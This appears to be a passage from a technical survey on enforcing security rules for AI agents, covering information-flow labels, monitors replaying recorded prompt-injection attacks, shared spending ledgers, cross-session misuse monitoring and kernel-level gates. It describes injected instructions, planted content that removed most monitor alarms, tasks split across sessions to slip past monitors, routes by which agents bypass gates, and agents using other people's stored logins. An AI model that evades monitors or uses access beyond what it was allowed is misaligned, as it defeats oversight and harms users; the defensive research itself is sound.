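FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if the exact sequence of tool calls the agent made were applied to data with a different secret, the result would look the same to outsiders. It doesn't cover whether the agent would have made the same calls if the secret had been different.

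Suppose an assistant reads that its user has diabetes and then forwards a public leaflet about diabetes to a colleague. The leaflet contains nothing secret, and forwarding it would look the same whatever the diagnosis, so these actions satisfy explicit secrecy even though the choice of leaflet reveals the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues argue that ruling out such leaks would mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which is the blunt rule from earlier. They consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise, and other data-tracking systems, such as TaintDroid for Android phones, have made the same one.

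How much this matters depends on the secret and on how often the attacker can try. One choice between two leaflets reveals at most one bit, which is very little of a long password but may be enough to show whether someone is ill.

### How labels block useful work

When Costa and colleagues added the gate to the ordinary agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. One untrusted message marks the whole context as untrusted, and the gate then blocks most of the tools the agent needs.

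FIDES recovered part of the loss, reaching 52.5% on banking and 47.6% on Slack. Many of its remaining failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. In some banking tasks, for instance, the agent has to read a file and do what it says, which is very hard to distinguish from an attack by the source of the instructions. The right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds in the data in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

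Other failures came from the model. GPT-4o confused the names of hidden variables and sometimes opened data that it didn't need. On travel tasks, where the policy seldom blocks anything, FIDES completed only 41%, while the ordinary agent with a gate completed 73%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and across all tasks it beat the ordinary agent with a gate by 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables, but the policy would still block the same actions.

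Labels can also lead an agent to decide with less information. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if the account showed a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions but showed the amounts. Without opening the descriptions, the agent decided that one large payment was suspicious and changed the password. It broke no rule, since it had acted only on trusted data, but the description might have shown that the payment was rent.

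Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so changes the context's confidentiality label to private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the gate blocks the comment or asks a person. To stop the agent from posting something public but false, the operator would also need a rule about trust, like the one that protects the file-writing tool.

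Microsoft lists two limits of the release. First, the software treats data from a tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label removes the protection without warning. Second, once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the text. One remedy under consideration is to let labels fade when the software compacts the context. That would need care, since a summary of untrusted text can still contain a planted instruction.

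Some researchers try to measure influence more finely, so that fewer labels spread. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for picking out the messages that matter to an output and regenerating it from those alone. The new output can have a less restrictive label because the model generated it without the other messages, although selecting the messages required reading all of them.

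*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a newer tracker, NeuroTaint, and reports its developers' tests of it against FIDES. In 140 harmless cases where the data did not affect the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 cases where data affected the action only through the agent's choice of steps, NeuroTaint caught 37 and FIDES caught 17. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, so we might expect it to miss such cases. But in 14 harmless cases where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES raised nine. This suggests that NeuroTaint infers influence partly from similar content. If so, its results are estimates, and an attacker can search for influences it misses. When *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field, neither the FIDES paper nor the NeuroTaint paper had passed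 peer review.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Label trackers attach provenance while the agent runs. Kekatos and colleagues instead studied what a monitor can do with the records that existing benchmarks keep. They converted recorded runs into lists of events and used a program called MonPoly to check the lists against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and when. No agent ran during the study, so the results show which runs a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

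Each of the study's five rules requires approval before one type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The recordings came from AgentDojo, STAC (attacks that chain calls that look harmless individually), and R-Judge (agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe).

| Recorded runs | Share with at least one rule broken |
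|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

MonPoly raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in another 17.7%, so a gate could have acted in time in both cases. The rate on R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records involve bad advice or private information in free text, which rules about action types don't cover.

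A gate that stopped three in ten ordinary runs would be unusable for most purposes. Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for choosing runs that a person should review. The share of runs flagged depended mostly on how often a setting involved money or messages. In travel, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of ordinary runs, compared with 97.4% and 79.2% in banking.

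The rules are about past events, but none of the three benchmarks records when an event happened, and the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The approvals are missing because the user sends only one message in an AgentDojo run, at the start, and so never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. In STAC, the user can speak again, but gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains.

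For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop and instructs the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Of 1,980 runs, 1,039 (52.5%) contain explicit permission before the change. A monitor could therefore apply the approval rules properly to such records. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

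Converting the recordings into events also introduced errors. An early version of the software treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so every call to `invite_user_to_slack` counted as an approval and silenced all the rules for the rest of the run. A gate with the same mistake would have let an agent approve its own actions by calling that tool. Fixing the mistake in the software raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

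### Checking where the payee came from

The recordings contain some information about where data came from. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the ordinary run it sends the money to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions, while in the attacked run it sends it to an account that appears only in an email.

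Kekatos and colleagues turned this difference into a rule that flags a transfer to payee *p* when

transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬ ◆ known(*p*).

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier point", so the rule flags any transfer to an account that has not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's data. It flagged 24.0% of ordinary banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about moving money, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The two rates for ordinary runs are based on only 25 runs. Across 700 ordinary runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

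A similar rule for emails, which flags recipients missing from the user's contacts, made a smaller difference. It reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

These rules check where an account number came from, but not why the agent chose it, so a planted instruction to pay a known supplier twice would pass. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. An auditor therefore needs more than a complete list of influences to tell whether the payment was justified.

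### When the record is false

If a rule treats known payees as safe, attackers have a reason to make their own accounts look known. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding content to runs that the monitor had flagged. The most effective content removed the alarm in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the email runs. It only had to mislead the software that read the record and decided which accounts were known, not a language model.

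Planted content can arrive in a tool result, so trusting only tool results does not solve the problem. The remedy was to tie each piece of provenance to the request that produced it, so that an account counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup the agent made. With this change, none of the planted content removed an alarm. In this test, the monitor flagged the same 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and the same 6 of 25 ordinary runs as before.

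The table shows what the monitor could do on the banking tasks as the record became richer.

| What the record contains | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Alarms that planted content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also which lookup returned the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | No approvals to check | No approvals to check | Not tested |
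| Also times and changes of state | No times to check | No times to check | Not tested |

The second and third rows differ only in the last column. A developer who tested both versions on records without planted content would find no difference and might ship the weaker one.

Even with this remedy, an attacker who can forge a lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, can make an account look known. Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must have existed before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must need the user's explicit confirmation. The first would stop an attacker from adding a contact during the task and then using it. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information.

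They therefore propose that every event in an agent's record should have twelve fields:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| When did it happen, and in which session? | Timestamp, session ID |
| Who did what, and with which tool? | Actor, tool, action |
| What or whom did it affect? | Object, recipient |
| Where did the data come from, and how far does the operator trust that source? | Source, trust domain |
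| Which approval covers it? | Approval ID |
| What changed? | State before, state after |

The agent's software already has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. With timestamps, for example, a monitor can require consent less than 24 hours before a data export. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a log to test this, and MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one 48 hours after. The fields only help if something fills them, and an approval field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve.

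Someone could also alter the record later. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. For instance, each entry can include a short digest of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the digest stored in the next. Wang and colleagues found this protection reported for few of the systems they surveyed. It would not have helped against the planted content, because nobody altered an entry in that test. The record correctly showed what had arrived, but the monitor misidentified its source.

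## Coverage across sessions, agents and routes to the outside world

Enforcing a rule requires a record of every event that counts towards it and a gate that every restricted action must pass through. Even an accurate log of one session doesn't show that another agent spent half the budget this morning, and a gate on the payment tool can't stop a payment that the agent makes by another route.

### Limits and barriers that agents share

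Suppose a company runs twenty purchasing agents that share a spending limit of $10,000 a day. If each agent has its own gate that sees only that agent's payments, then by the two-histories argument, no gate can determine whether a $600 order would break the limit.

Instead of keeping a shared ledger, the company could give each agent its own limit of $500. The total could then never exceed $10,000, but an agent that needed to spend $600 couldn't, even on a day when the other nineteen spent nothing. In Ray's terms, the separate limits are sound but not transparent. With a shared ledger, the gates can allow the $600 whenever that much of the $10,000 is left.

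Information barriers also depend on what several agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial institution whose advisory agent reads files on a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but Kaptein and colleagues worry that the reply may leave the advisory agent holding information from both sides of the barrier. The request could also leak information, since asking how quickly the firm could sell one company's shares hints that something is about to happen to that company.

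The trading agent's gate receives the same question whether or not the advisory agent has opened the deal files, so the gate also needs a record of whether it has. Software can provide this by labelling the advisory agent when it opens the files and copying the label onto every message it then sends. The firm can then block labelled messages, or deliver them and stop the trading agent from dealing in that company's shares.

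### The privacy budget

Disclosures about a person also add up. If an assistant gives out a customer's postcode in one session, their date of birth in another and their sex in a third, the three answers together may identify the customer even though no single one does. Nobody has a formula for how much each sentence of ordinary text adds to that risk, but there is one for statistics, and it gives the clearest example of a limit that requires a ledger of past disclosures.

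*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, applies to procedures that add random noise to answers about a database. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

If ε is 0.1, then e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%. For two answers with separate noise, the factors multiply, and e<sup>ε₁</sup> · e<sup>ε₂</sup> = e<sup>ε₁ + ε₂</sup>, so the values of ε add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1 and a factor of about 2.7.

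Suppose a hospital answers the question "How many patients have HIV?" with ε = 0.1. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the presence of any one patient. But if someone asks 10,000 times and averages the answers, the error falls to about 0.14, which reveals the exact count. Someone who did this before and after one patient's admission could learn that patient's diagnosis. The last question is identical to the first, so checking each question separately cannot distinguish them.

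The hospital can prevent this by setting a total budget of, say, ε = 1. A ledger adds 0.1 for each answer, and the gate refuses the eleventh question. The refusal depends only on the ledger, so it reveals nothing about the patients.

Differential privacy compares what the system would do with two different databases, but a gate has access to only one of them. The gate can still enforce the limit on total ε by adding up what each answer uses, because someone has proved in advance how much ε each kind of noisy answer uses.

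The privacy budget applies to the whole database, so all users draw on the same total, even strangers with separate accounts and different AI models. If each user had a separate budget, they could combine their answers and learn more than any one budget allows. The same problem arises when two hospitals hold records on the same patient. Each may stay within its own budget, but the patient's total loss of privacy is the sum of both losses, and neither hospital's budget tracks that sum.

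### Two agents and one balance

A shared ledger also has to handle agents that act at the same time. Suppose $500 remains in a budget and two agents each try to spend $400.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $500 | | $500 |
| 2 | | Reads $500 | $500 |
| 3 | Pays $400 | Pays $400 | $500 |
| 4 | Writes $100 | | $100 |
| 5 | | Writes $100 | $100 |

Either payment would have been fine alone, and both gates did the subtraction correctly, but together the agents have spent $800 from a $500 budget. The ledger also wrongly shows $100 left, which a third agent could spend.

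To prevent this, the ledger has to check the balance and subtract the amount in one indivisible step before the payment. Agent A asks to reserve $400, and the ledger lowers the balance from $500 to $100. When agent B's request arrives a moment later, the balance is too low, so the ledger refuses it. If the bank confirms A's payment, the reservation becomes permanent. If the bank rejects the payment, the ledger returns the $400. If the outcome is unclear, it is safest to keep the money reserved until someone has checked with the bank. Similarly, the Agenra monitor counts an email against the quota before the mail tool runs.

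Every payment has to wait for the ledger to reserve the money, and requests for the same balance have to queue. If each reservation takes 5 milliseconds, the ledger can handle at most 200 a second for that balance. A ledger on another continent might add a tenth of a second to each payment. Both delays are small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose an action.

Unclear outcomes can cause much longer delays. If A's payment hangs for ten minutes and then fails, B has waited ten minutes for money that nobody spent. The ledger could release reservations after one minute, but if A's payment then went through, the agents would overspend.

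An agent that loses its connection to the ledger must either stop paying or pay without checking the ledger. The company can reduce this problem by giving each of the two agents $250 in advance to spend while disconnected. The total stays within $500, but neither agent can then make a $400 payment alone.

Some shared records don't need reservations. Two servers can each note that an agent has read a deal file and merge their notes later, in any order, without losing anything. Timing still matters, because a message will go out if the gate approves it before the note arrives.

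### Harmless requests that add up to a harmful task

A person who wants help with something a provider forbids may ask for it in parts that look harmless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a 2025 cyberattack on thirty targets that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two harmful tasks and counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of what the task needed. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% over one conversation and 37.4% over separate sessions. For some models, splitting the task made little difference.

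The provider needs a record of these requests because whether it should answer one depends on the others. No formula totals their harm the way adding up ε totals privacy loss, so a fallible judge has to decide from the record. Researchers have tried several ways of choosing what to record.

Within one conversation, the monitor can read everything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared a monitor that saw the whole conversation so far with one that saw only the agent's current message. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the monitor that saw the whole conversation caught 95.6% of split tasks, and the other caught 78.4%.

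The timing of alarms was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carried out the overall goal. The monitor with the full history raised its first alarm inside this window in only 16.6% of cases, mostly because it raised the alarm too early. When the monitor had the same history but judged only the agent's current action, the figure rose to 43.3%. Even when judging only actions, most models used as monitors also raised alarms in 28% to 48% of conversations where the agent was about to refuse the harmful request. One model generated all the agents' messages and tool results, so performance on real traffic could differ.

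Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) followed simulated users across sessions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. A record of each user's most recent requests loses old evidence as ordinary requests accumulate, so they kept the 30 requests that a classifier had rated most harmful and had a second model judge the user from that list. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A large volume of harmless requests still caused many more false alarms.

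Isak and Dressman keep no requests at all. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which of these capabilities the user obtained, giving a row of bits *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The user's record is

*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *v*<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ *v*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where ∨ means that a bit is 1 if it is 1 in any session. If one session gives 1000 and another gives 0010, the record is 1010. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing. The system flags the user when the record covers a set share of the list for any attack.

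The record of capabilities caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A shortlist of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. The test used 336 scenarios, so if half were attacks, the record caught only five more than the shortlist. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions. The record held up better than the shortlist when copies of one session flooded the history. With 25 copies, its detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the shortlist's fell from 59% to 43%. It can recognise only the attacks that experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman tested only two.

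These records belong to one user, so they miss a task spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues avoid this by grouping requests by content:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and adds it to the nearest group.
3. When a request looks suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

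About 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay, because the last step rarely runs. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, this monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, with false alarms on 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0%, with false alarms on 2.72%. At 100 to 1, this monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one caught 55%, both with false alarms on 1.47%.

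At a rate of 1.47%, the provider refuses a legitimate request in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. An attack also counts as detected if the monitor refuses even one of its harmful requests, so some detected attacks may have achieved part of their goal. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps but "does not solve" the problem.

### Where the record ends

Each of these monitors covers only one company's traffic. No ledger spans rival providers, which have commercial and legal reasons not to share customers' conversations. Even if they did share them, they have no common identifier to show that two accounts belong to the same person. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends nothing to any provider.

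Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that changing accounts takes work, such as setting up new payment methods, and that frequent changes may themselves look unusual. Providers could also adopt identity checks like those banks use. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices. These measures would make it harder to stay anonymous, but they would not combine different companies' records.

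A limit is easier to enforce across models when it protects a single resource. Every payment from a company's bank account goes through its bank, whichever model proposed it, so the bank can track the total. A hospital can likewise keep a privacy budget for its own database without identifying who is querying it. But knowledge that any of several models could supply has no such central point, so a limit on how much of it one person collects can only be partial.

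### Records as a risk

Keeping records across sessions puts users' privacy at risk, even when the records work as intended. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A provider that can connect a person's requests over several months can also learn about their health, work and politics, and so can anyone who steals the records.

Stored data can also cause harm when nobody steals it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents with a memory shared between users of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The memory mixed 763 past logins from all users, and it returned another person's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. The agents rarely used these logins. But in a stress test, the memory lacked the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's. Seven agents then used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed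 the other person's account in up to 43%.

Naming the owner beside each login reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. It also made each model complete three to five fewer tasks when the memory was clean, and naming the wrong owner brought most of the misuse back. Agents should not have had access to these records, and a gate's ledger can be stored where only the gate can read it.

Operators can also reduce the risk by storing less and deleting it sooner. How far they can go depends on the rule:

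| Rule | What the gate has to keep | When the operator can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap for each recipient (P2) | One total for each recipient | When the day ends |
| Nothing after revocation (P3) | One yes-or-no fact | When the user restores access or closes the account |
| Information barrier | Which deals each agent has seen | When the deals become public |
| Privacy budget | The sum of ε so far | When the data no longer needs protection |
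| No forbidden task in parts | Capabilities or suspicious requests for each user | No natural date |

The objection is weak for the first two rules, because the bank already has a record of the payments and a revocation reveals almost nothing about the user.

The last rule is much more intrusive. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' shortlist keeps the requests a user would least like others to read. The bits in Isak and Dressman's system take up far less space and contain no text, but a bit marking someone as having obtained part of a weapon is still an accusation. If the provider has deleted the conversation, the user can't show that the model misread it. Deleting the bits after 30 days would limit the damage from mistakes, but the monitor would then miss any task that took longer. A provider has to decide whether the harm a rule is meant to prevent is serious enough to justify the record, and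 for most ordinary rules it probably isn't.

### Routes around the gate

A complete ledger is of little use if actions can bypass the gate. *Complete mediation* requires every action with an outside effect to pass through the gate. This was Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, and it is hard to meet with agents because people give them general-purpose tools.

Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that may send email only through a tool with a gate, but can also write and run code. If it writes its own function for sending email, those emails bypass the gate. The agent might do this without intending to break a rule, for example because the official tool returned an error.

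| Route | How an action misses the gate | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | A command sends data without calling any of the agent's tools | Remove it, or confine it to an environment whose only exit is the gate |
| Generated code | The agent writes its own version of a restricted tool | Run the code where it cannot reach the outside service |
| Spare credentials | A stored password lets the agent use an account directly | Let only the gate hold passwords and access keys |
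| Open network path | A program contacts the bank itself | Block every connection except the one to the gate |

The logins in the AppWorld memory are spare credentials of this kind. Telling an agent who they belong to makes misuse less likely, but the agent can still use them. If the gate holds the passwords and adds them only after approving an action, the agent has no passwords to use elsewhere.

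An action that avoids the gate also makes the ledger wrong. Suppose P2 has a cap of $500 and the agent pays Dana $400 by another route. The counter stays at zero, so the gate, applying its rule correctly, will still allow the full $500 through the official tool, and Dana can receive $900.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Commands and generated code still need the operating system to open files and network connections, so an operator can control access there. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which does this on Linux. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when certain events occur.

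Linux lets these programs attach at several places. At some, the program runs before the operation and can block it, while at others it runs during or after the operation and can only report it. Basin drew the same distinction for monitors in general. When someone writes a policy, BPFence rejects it if enforcing it would require blocking an event that BPFence can only observe.

One of Galletta's policies works like Schneider's two-state automaton. When a process reads a sensitive file, an eBPF program sets a flag for that process. If the process later tries to open a network connection, another eBPF program finds the flag and denies the connection. The two programs share state through a table in the kernel. Because the kernel may run them on several processors at once, BPFence atomically performs each update that reads a value and writes it back, as the budget ledger must.

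Older Linux filters can block all connections or none, but cannot base that decision on an earlier file read. Tracking past events slows the machine somewhat. In a test that only opened and closed files, a policy with one rule added 18.2% to the time of each operation, and a policy with ten conditions on past events added 32.8%. A busy web server under a more realistic policy handled 5.5% fewer requests per second.

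Galletta tested seven policies, each against one program that imitated an attack and one that did something similar but legitimate. BPFence blocked six of the attacks, raised an alert for the seventh as its policy specified, and let all the legitimate programs finish. These tests show that the policies work as written, but they give little evidence of how often such policies would interrupt an agent at work.

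The kernel can monitor files, processes and connections, but it has little information about what they mean. When an agent makes an encrypted call to a bank, the kernel can read the bank's address but not the payee or the amount, so it can't enforce P2. But it can block every process except the payment gate from connecting to the bank, and the gate can then check the amount.

A kernel gate also covers only the machine it runs on. If an agent asks an online service to send an email, the email leaves from the service's computers, which the operator's kernel doesn't control.

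Galletta proves that BPFence detects every violation if every relevant event reaches the monitor and some event arrives after each deadline. The proof also assumes that nobody attacks the kernel itself and that attackers don't try to get around a policy they know. In practice, BPFence can catch some attempts to get around a policy. For example, a policy that tracks individual processes would miss an attack that continues in a new process, so BPFence passes a process's flags on to any process it starts. It doesn't yet follow data between separate cooperating processes. The proof can't establish that its conditions hold on a particular machine, so the operator has to check them.

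### When the gate fails

When the gate crashes or the ledger doesn't respond, the software around the agent must either block the action or let it through. For a rule like P2, it should block the action. Otherwise, anyone who could overload or crash the gate could remove the cap, and an accidental failure could remove it too. Failures are also likely when many agents are busy, which is when shared limits matter most.

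Blocking means the agents can't pay anyone until the ledger is available again. The small advance allowances from the budget example also reduce this problem, because they let an agent keep making minor payments without exceeding the total. Blocking is the wrong choice for an action that a rule requires, such as reporting a data breach, so the operator needs a second way to send the report.

Small technical details can leave gaps in enforcement. BPFence won't start if its memory is too small for the policy. But when its table of pending deadlines fills up, it discards the least recently used entry, so it could lose a deadline and miss the violation. Updates could also leave a gap if the old policy were removed before the new one was ready, so BPFence loads the new policy completely before it detaches the old one.

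Operators can test much of this. They can switch off the ledger and confirm that payments stop, or run a harmless program in the agent's environment that tries each route out. They can also compare the ledger with the bank's statement. If a payment is on the statement but not in the ledger, either it bypassed the gate or the ledger failed to record it. This comparison finds a gap only after money has moved, and it works only where someone outside the system keeps a record, as a bank does for payments. Nobody keeps such a record when an agent copies a confidential document to an outside server.

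## Properties that depend on meaning

A gate that enforces P2 compares numbers, and one that enforces P3 looks up a yes-or-no fact. To enforce P1, which forbids emailing personal data to anyone off the approved list, a gate must also determine whether the text contains personal data. "She can't come on Thursday, the chemotherapy makes her too tired" contains no name, address or number, but it is personal data if the recipient knows who "she" is. A counter can't determine this, so the gate has to rely on a judge, which will sometimes be wrong. Ray's theorem about enforceable rules assumes that the gate's facts are always right, but for P1 an operator can at best achieve a low and known error rate.

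### Two error rates and the frontier between them

A judge usually returns a score for how likely an action is to break the rule, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating actions that score below the threshold, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that score at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more acceptable actions.

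Ray uses an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves, one for acceptable actions and one for violating ones, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. This is a good judge, with an AUC of about 0.96, where 0.5 would be guessing. Its error rates work out as follows:

| Violating actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
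| 0.25% | 62% |

The curve through these points is the judge's frontier, the lowest false-block rate it allows at each miss rate. A cruder judge makes it easier to see why clever software around the judge can't get below the frontier. Suppose a judge only sorts emails into three groups:

| Group | Share of violating emails | Share of acceptable emails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% |
| Amber | 30% | 25% |
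| Green | 10% | 70% |

Blocking red emails misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of acceptable emails. Blocking amber emails too misses 10% of violations and blocks 30% of acceptable emails. To miss 25%, the gate can block every red email and a random half of the amber ones, which blocks 17.5% of acceptable emails. No other way of choosing among the groups blocks fewer acceptable emails at that miss rate, because red emails give the most caught violations for each acceptable email blocked, and amber ones come next. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that blocking in this order is always optimal. A wrapper that adds a vote, a retry or another threshold can only change how often the gate blocks each group.

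Doing better requires splitting the groups, either with new information or with a better reading of the same text. A stronger model may notice distinctions that a weaker model's score doesn't capture, so it can improve on the weaker model's frontier, but not on the frontier set by the email itself. In the two-histories case, the judge sees exactly the same thing for a violation and an acceptable action, so the two error rates always sum to at least 1.

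An operator can also make mistakes less harmful. If the gate saves a suspicious email as a draft instead of discarding it, the user can send a wrongly blocked email with one click.

### Errors over many attempts

If a judge misses a share β of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* violating attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)<sup>*H*</sup>. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this chance is about 64%. Keeping the chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26%, at which Ray's artificial judge blocks 62% of acceptable actions.

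In most runs, few actions are violations. If each of 20 actions has a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one violation gets through falls to about 10%. But an attacker can make every attempt a violation and keep changing the wording. The calculation also treats the judge's errors as independent, which is only approximately true. A judge that always gives the same text the same score will refuse an identical email all 20 times if it refuses it once, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it.

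Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 10% of acceptable actions, and the gate blocks an action if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1% of violations and wrongly blocks 19% of acceptable actions. If both judges miss the same violations, the pair still misses 10%. Two language models trained on similar text probably share many blind spots.

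### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

An operator doesn't know a judge's true frontier, only its scores on some examples. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose a threshold from such examples without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. In the version Ray uses, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* violating actions and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a target miss rate τ.
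3. Multiply *n* + 1 by τ and round down to a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and block every action that reaches it.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. A new violating action is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined ranking, and the gate misses it only if it is among the lowest five, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

If *k* is 0, there is no such score and the gate blocks everything. With a 5% target, this happens when there are fewer than 19 examples. Longer runs need many more examples. To keep the chance of any violation in a 20-step run below 5%, Ray divides the target by 20, which gives 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 examples. An operator can avoid the division by calibrating on complete runs, but those must resemble future complete runs.

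The guarantee is an average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, so one unlucky set can produce a gate that misses more than 5% of violations. The method also requires future violations to resemble the examples closely enough that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. The guarantee does not limit how many acceptable actions the gate blocks. A gate that blocks every email meets any target for misses, so a certificate means little unless the operator also reports the false-block rate.

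Attackers break the assumption that future violations resemble past ones. Ray proves that if rewording can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the bound for a run of *H* steps rises by *H*η. If η is one percentage point, a 5% bound over 20 steps becomes 25%. Calibrating to a stricter target can compensate, but only if the operator knows an upper limit on η. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit, since a better attack may exist.

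### Ray's tests of real judges

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

At a 5% target miss rate, calibration set every judge's threshold to block everything because there was too little data. Ray used half the examples to set the threshold and half to test it, which left 17 or 18 violations for calibration, fewer than the 19 the method needs. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the user tasks. At a 20% target, it missed about 14%, but the uncertainty range extends to 26%, so the test doesn't confirm that it met the target.

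These figures are weak evidence of how well judges can do in practice, because the judges saw only short instructions, without the tool calls or the history, and an attacker's goal can look just like a user's request. On a separate set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model missed about 6% of violations and blocked 3% of acceptable calls at the 10% target.

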